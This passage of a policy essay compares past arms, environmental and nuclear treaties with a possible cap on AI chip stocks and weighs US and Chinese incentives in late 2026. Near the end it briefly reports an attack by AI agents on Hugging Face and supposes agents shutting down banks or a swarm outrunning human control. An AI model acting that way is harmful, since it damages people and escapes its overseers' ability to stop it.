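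The launcher freeze did much less to limit destructive power. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States replaced 550 older single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, so the same number of launchers held 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet number grew even faster.

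The freeze let the Soviet Union keep more launchers because the United States had more bombers and better missiles. Many senators disliked the unequal limits, and Congress approved the agreement but asked that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers. The freeze formally expired in 1977, though both sides said they would keep to it. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build new defenses.

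### Greenhouse gases, 1997

The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or that set limits for rich countries without setting them for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

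Sunstein also cited estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. These estimates came from one economic model, and later estimates of climate damage are much higher. But the figures Sunstein cited help explain why the United States, which had pushed for limits on CFCs, refused to limit carbon.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, with a target of cutting emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they had risen to about 17% above the 1990 level, partly because of Alberta's growing oil industry. The government said meeting the target would mean buying C$14 billion of credits from other countries. It announced Canada's withdrawal in December 2011, and the country left a year later without paying anything.

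### Conditions for success, and the exceptions

The five cases differ in a few ways that seem to have affected how they ended:

| Limit | Did the limited activity earn money? | Was there a substitute? | Were losers paid? | Could outsiders gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | No | Cruisers and carriers | Japan, with a freeze on bases | Not until Japan left |
| Seal hunting at sea | Yes | Hunting on land | Yes, in skins | Not easily, because of the import ban |
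| CFCs | Yes | For most uses | Poorer countries, from a fund | Not easily, because of trade bans |
| Missiles and defenses | No | More warheads per missile | No | No |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes | Costly or partial | Mostly not | Yes |

Governments can more easily limit something that only costs them money. Scrapping battleships made it easier for governments to balance their budgets the next year, while Canada would have had to restrict an industry that employed its voters. But governments have also restricted profitable industries without compensating them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling, although companies in Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union were still earning money from it.

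The whaling moratorium passed because most of the countries that voted for it no longer hunted whales. Japan withdrew its formal objection after the United States threatened to exclude Japan's fishing fleet from American waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019. The moratorium saved many whales, but it did so by imposing the cost on a minority of countries that had little power to resist. The cost of a chip cap would fall mainly on the United States, which no group of countries could outvote or threaten in this way.

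Substitutes make limits easier to accept because people can keep most of what they valued. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement is a partial exception, since Iran had no substitute for its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran agreed to cut them from about 19,000 to 6,104 for ten years, with only 5,060 enriching uranium. It also accepted limits on research into better models, which avoided the loophole that had weakened the 1972 freeze on launchers.

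In return, other countries lifted sanctions, so Iran could use tens of billions of dollars of its own frozen money and sell more oil. The cut was also less painful than it appeared, because Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power plant. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran started exceeding the limits a year later. Compensation is a weak basis for a lasting limit if another government can withdraw it.

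Payment seems to matter most when the limited thing is profitable. Shipbuilders lost orders under the naval treaty but couldn't persuade governments to keep paying for battleships. Even Kyoto partly fits this pattern, because Russia stood to make a lot of money from it. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions, and its emissions had since fallen by about a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so it could sell the unused allowance. Russia ratified in 2004, which brought the protocol into force.

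Fear of losing business to nonmembers has stopped several agreements. The sealing ban of 1897 failed without Britain, and the Senate's objection to Kyoto was mainly about China and India. That concern had some basis, since China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012. Yet a government that wants a limit enough can accept some competition from nonmembers. The 15 countries that belonged to the European Union in 1997 cut their emissions by more than Kyoto required. They gave their industries many free permits under a carbon market, and their voters cared more about the climate.

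These examples are a poor basis for estimating the odds of a chip treaty, because famous treaties are a biased sample. Two to four of the five succeeded, or 40% to 80%, depending on how one judges the agreements on ships and missiles. Adding the sealing ban of 1897, the Geneva naval talks of 1927 and the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 reduces the success rate to 22% to 44%. On arms limits, the Hague conferences produced only resolutions calling for further study, as Harding and Hughes recount. Including limits that governments discussed privately and dropped would reduce the rate further.

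### How AI chips compare

The cases involving profitable goods are a better guide to AI chip limits than the battleship case is, because chips earn revenue. The AI buildout still somewhat resembles the naval race of 1921, since technology companies are borrowing heavily to keep up with each other and a few might be relieved to stop. But they expect to earn the money back. Governments also count on AI investment for growth, as they counted on warship building in the 1930s, when the naval treaty collapsed.

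Among the commercial cases, chips look more like fossil fuels than CFCs. CFCs brought in 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell their replacement. Nvidia gets close to 90% of its revenue from its data-center business and has no comparable product to sell instead. Refrigerators still kept food cold with a new coolant, but users under a tight chip cap would get less service, even though more efficient software can replace some of the missing chips.

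AI chips are also hard to separate from ordinary commerce because inspectors can't tell a chip's purpose by looking at it. Hughes' proposal left out naval aircraft because commercial planes were too easy to adapt for war. The treaty could, however, ban preparations to mount heavy guns on merchant ships, because a gun mount is plainly military.

The benefits of a cap are uncertain too. American officials could estimate how many skin cancers cutting CFCs would prevent, and conclude that the cuts were worthwhile even if other countries did nothing. No comparable estimate exists for AI. A limit in the United States alone would reduce the risk of an accident in an American laboratory, at least until others caught up, but it could increase the risk that China builds a dangerous system first. The value of acting alone therefore depends on which risk is greater.

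Following the model of the seal convention, the United States could compensate countries that agree to hold fewer chips by giving them a share of its computing capacity. Fifteen percent of the American stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 2.2 million H100e, not far below the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China a few months later. The United States could provide that capacity from its own data centers, so it would not need to move any chips.

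But sealskins are better compensation than remote computing. Canada kept its skins once the Americans had delivered them, whereas an American official could cut off a Chinese user's access at any time, much as the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The convention also increased the number of seals, while a chip cap would reduce the total computing from which any compensation could be drawn. Compensating the owners of empty data centers would be an additional cost.

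A treaty should be able to constrain non-members more easily for chips than for carbon, because almost anyone can burn coal but only a few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If its members included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, they could refuse to supply countries outside the treaty, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. This would effectively limit a country that wanted to host data centers but had no chip industry. It would limit China less, since China's own chips are improving, and it would not limit the United States at all if it refused to join.

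Agreeing on each country's share would also be difficult. Japan accepted 60% of the American battleship tonnage and got a valuable concession on bases, but still left the treaty over the ratio. If a treaty froze chip stocks at current levels, China would have about 14% of the American stock. An equal cap looks no easier. In 1972, US senators demanded as many missiles as the Soviet Union had, and an equal cap on chips would require the United States to give up most of its lead.

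The ten-year halt in battleship construction would be even harder to apply to chips. Battleships lasted 20 years or more, so a navy that stopped building for ten still had a fleet. Most chips would be worn out or obsolete after ten years. The naval treaty also scheduled a conference after eight years to consider new technology. Even if an uncapped chip stock only doubled each year, it would grow 256-fold in eight years. A chip treaty would therefore need a review every year or so, and each review would give members another chance to demand better terms.

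A short notice period would be dangerous for the same reason. The seal convention and Kyoto required a year's notice before a member could leave, and the ABM Treaty required only six months. When Japan gave notice in 1934, the naval treaty stayed in force for two more years, which gave the other navies time to plan. A large data center takes about two years to build, so a country that prepared secretly and then gave six months' notice could start filling its new data centers with chips long before its rivals had finished building theirs.

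## Would the main AI powers accept a cap now?

A worldwide cap would need the agreement of the United States and China, which together hold about four-fifths of the world's AI computing. As of December 2026, neither has publicly proposed one. Each would like to limit the other, but is least likely to accept the terms that suit the other best.

### How to divide 20 million H100e

Suppose negotiators start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, with rough shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China. The table shows how much each country could hold under different rules.

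| Rule | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | American H100e per Chinese H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional freeze | 14.4 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Equal ceilings of 5 million | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, with the American stock frozen | 14.4 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Equal shares per person, 20 million worldwide | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

Equal caps of 5 million H100e would require the United States to give up 9.4 million, about two-thirds of its stock. The remainder would be less than the 6.1 million that the five leading American developers alone used at the end of 2025. China, meanwhile, could grow its stock 2.5-fold. An American president would probably find those terms very hard to defend at home.

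A proportional freeze would take nothing from existing users, but China would have to accept the United States having about seven times as much AI computing. China also has four times as many people, so the United States would have about 30 times as much per person.

Counting chips by owner could make a freeze look even worse to China. American companies own at least 74% of the world's AI computing and Chinese companies just over 5%, a ratio of around 14 to one. The United States would therefore prefer to count by owner under a freeze, but by location under equal ceilings, so that American-owned chips abroad didn't use up its allowance.

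### What each side expects without a treaty

Whether a government signs also depends on what it expects to happen without a treaty. Suppose that without one, the American chip stock would grow 2.6-fold a year, in line with the projected growth of the world's stock, while China's would grow either more slowly or faster.

| After two years | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
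|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14.4 | 2 | 7.2 |
| No treaty, China's stock doubles each year | 97 | 8 | 12 |
| No treaty, China's stock triples each year | 97 | 18 | 5.4 |

If China's stock only doubles each year, China falls further behind. A Chinese leader who mainly feared American superiority would prefer the freeze, while one who mainly wanted chips for Chinese businesses would rather have 8 million H100e than 2 million. The United States would give up computing and some of its lead, so it would sign only if it feared AI itself. If China's stock triples each year instead, the freeze protects the American lead, so the United States has a reason to sign and China has a reason to refuse.

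Epoch AI's evidence favors the slower case. It estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. A treaty that guaranteed China some supply could therefore be worth a lot to it.

But leaders act on their own forecasts. President Trump claims that the United States is ten years ahead of China in chipmaking (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are trying to develop their own (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If Americans expect their lead to grow and the Chinese expect it to shrink, both will reject a freeze.

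### Terms that might bridge the gap

Japan accepted a ratio of 5 to 3 for battleships in 1922. The same ratio for chips would let China more than quadruple its stock without the United States cutting its own, although the American stock would have to stop growing.

Phased convergence would let both countries grow at different rates. If the treaty allowed the American stock to grow 20% a year and China's 50%, the ratio after t years would be:

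ratio = 7.2 × (1.2 ÷ 1.5)^t

After five years the United States could hold 36 million H100e and China 15 million, a ratio of 2.4. Their stocks would be equal after almost nine years. The United States would have less reason to stay in the treaty as its lead shrank, and China would know this when it signed.

China might also be unable to fill its allowance. To reach 15 million H100e, it would need at least 13 million new ones in five years, plus replacements. If Nvidia sells 20 million H100e in 2026, Huawei's total, at less than 4% of that, would be under 800,000. The United States would therefore concede little by accepting a generous Chinese ceiling, unless it also sold China the chips to fill it. China would probably insist on a guaranteed supply of those chips.

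Shared access could let China use more computing than it holds. The United States and China could, for instance, put 1 million H100e, equal to half of China's stock, in a neutral country and let inspectors from both sides monitor them. The treaty would have to stop either government from cutting off the other, which is difficult when American companies design the chips and write much of the software.

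American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access on November 16, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Washington wants guardrails without a slowdown

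At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, which he calls "superintelligence" or SI. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation" at the start of that sentence, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* has "globalist regulation." VOA's wording would rule out a treaty more directly, but a binding cap would conflict with both.

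The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same news conference, he urged American communities to accept data centers.

Trump also threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centers abroad (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026). He hadn't discussed the idea with his staff, so it may come to nothing. If it became policy, more of the world's chips would be in the United States, and a cap based on where chips are located would require the country to make a larger cut.

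The White House has asked companies for voluntary commitments. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord in September on internal and external reviews of the technology. At a follow-up meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these and other commitments, none of which concerns the number of chips a company may own.

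### Beijing wants safety talks and more AI

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. But China is also trying to use AI as widely as possible. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A freeze at 2 million H100e would make those targets much harder to reach. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI, and a freeze would also weaken its appeal to them.

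In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while keeping its own technological advantage. A freeze at seven to one would fit that description.

### The US–China dialogue so far

In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promised another exchange by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

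The most specific result officials have described is an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement included it, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved and that the presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

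A channel for reporting incidents does not reduce either side's computing power. Agreeing to one is a sign that the two governments can talk about AI, but it is very weak evidence that they would give up chips.

### Countries outside the bargain

The rest of the world has 18% of the computing power, or 3.6 million H100 equivalents, for about 6.5 billion people. That is roughly 0.6 per 1,000 people, compared with 42 per 1,000 in the United States. A worldwide freeze would hold poorer countries near that level just as their businesses started to adopt AI.

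Many governments want a better position in the existing supply chain. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and secure supply chains. Soon afterwards Trump said "there really is no third place" in AI, which would not reassure a partner that hoped to help set the rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changing chip policies already give middle powers a reason not to depend on AI infrastructure they don't control.

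A treaty could exempt countries other than the United States and China up to one H100e per 1,000 people. Together, these countries could then hold 6.5 million H100e, almost twice their present stock. But if American and Chinese companies could build and use data centers there, they would quickly use up the exemption. The treaty would have to count those chips against the companies' home countries, which would discourage the foreign investment that many of the host countries want.

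### Support for slowing AI is not support for a cap

The best-known call to slow down came in September from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised, as Anthropic had, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026).

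Amodei wants to limit chips, but only China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that a country restricting their access to chips wants to slow AI development jointly.

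His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It sets out five principles for legislation, which *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026, in Japanese) describes in full. Under these principles, authorities could block the training or release of unsafe models, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. None of the principles limits chip stocks, and during the waiting period a company could use every chip it owns to serve customers.

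Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company whose shares had just started trading, but it does not affect Anthropic's supply of computing.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would impose such a ban. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports.

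That is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a developer could still train another DeepSeek-V3 but not another Grok 4. Companies couldn't modify the covered models during the pause, but they could apparently keep serving those already released on as many chips as they liked. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

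The bill is still in committee. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Stanton (2026) thinks AI legislation could then move forward (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump says he won't hesitate to use his veto, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override it. A formal treaty needs a president willing to negotiate it and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

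### Voters object to the buildings

In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. These figures don't show how many would accept slower or more expensive services to limit AI.

Local votes on data centers come closer to a limit on hardware. In the November 2026 elections, American communities voted on roughly 45 data center measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A company that meets their objections by paying for its own power plant can still install as many chips as the site will hold.

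A company blocked in one county can also build in the next. Even if every state stopped new construction, owners could put better chips in the data centers they already have. Local opposition could slow the growth of the American stock, but without any Chinese limit in return, which is what worries Washington most.

### How an incident could change minds

The best argument that a cap could become acceptable is that governments would be more willing to bear its cost after a disaster. Suppose a freeze would cost the United States $300 billion a year, the rough estimate for the second year of a freeze on inference, and officials think an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The freeze is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 3 percentage points. An official who puts the whole risk at 1% a year would refuse. If AI agents then shut down banks in both countries,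 the same official might put the risk at 10%, and a freeze that removed a third of it would be worthwhile.

Smaller events have already changed some positions. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, one of which was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November, after a series of outages disrupted flights and banks. He denied that the outages were connected, and his talks with Xi may have mattered more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that deadly military mistakes will recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider."

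An incident could just as easily speed up the race. If Americans blamed a Chinese system, Washington would probably want more chips for its own defense. Bessent already argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A cap would be more likely if an accident hurt both countries and both agreed on its cause.

Even then, politicians in a hurry would probably start with existing proposals, which in the United States are testing rules, waiting periods and limits on training. A stock cap would have a better chance if the incident had depended on the number of chips, for example if a huge swarm of agents had kept working faster than people could stop it.

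### How waiting raises the price

A low cap becomes harder to accept every year as commercial dependence on AI chips grows. The table shows how much the United States would have to give up to meet a ceiling of 5 million H100e if its share stays at 72% and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | American stock (million H100e) | Cut needed to reach 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 65% |
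| 2026 | 38 | 87% |
| 2027 | 99 | 95% |

By 2027, businesses may also have reorganized around AI agents and laid off some of the people who did that work, so they couldn't quickly go back. Investors have more at stake too. An AI sell-off helped pull the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 3.7% on November 20, and any government considering a cap would have to expect a larger fall.

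This argument is weaker against a freeze. A freeze at the end of 2027 would allow almost seven times as much computing as one at the end of 2025, so users would find it easier to tolerate. But it would do less to limit what a country could train if it broke the treaty, and companies would have far more unfinished data centers to protect.

The pressure to keep growing builds steadily, while a serious incident may never happen, or may divide the two countries if it does. So the odds of a low cap are probably falling each year, though a financial crash could temporarily reverse that.

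### What to watch for

The clearest sign of movement toward a cap would be a reference to chip numbers in an official American or Chinese text. Even an agreement to disclose the locations of their large data centers to each other would matter, because the two countries can't negotiate a cap without a count of chips. The joint guardrails would not bring a cap closer if they cover only testing and military decisions.

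Trade policy will be another sign of whether a cap is likely. The current trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. If Washington offered to relax chip controls in exchange for inspections, it would be proposing the kind of bargain a cap needs. A tax on American data centers abroad, or new Chinese countermeasures over remote access, would make such a bargain less likely.

If Huawei's production rose well above 4% of Nvidia's, the United States would have more reason to want a freeze and China would have less. A congressional hearing on the Sanders–Casar bill would show interest in limiting training, but not in a cap unless there were also an amendment that counted chips. If an accident happens, the first thing to look for is whether the two governments use their new channel to investigate it together or to blame each other.
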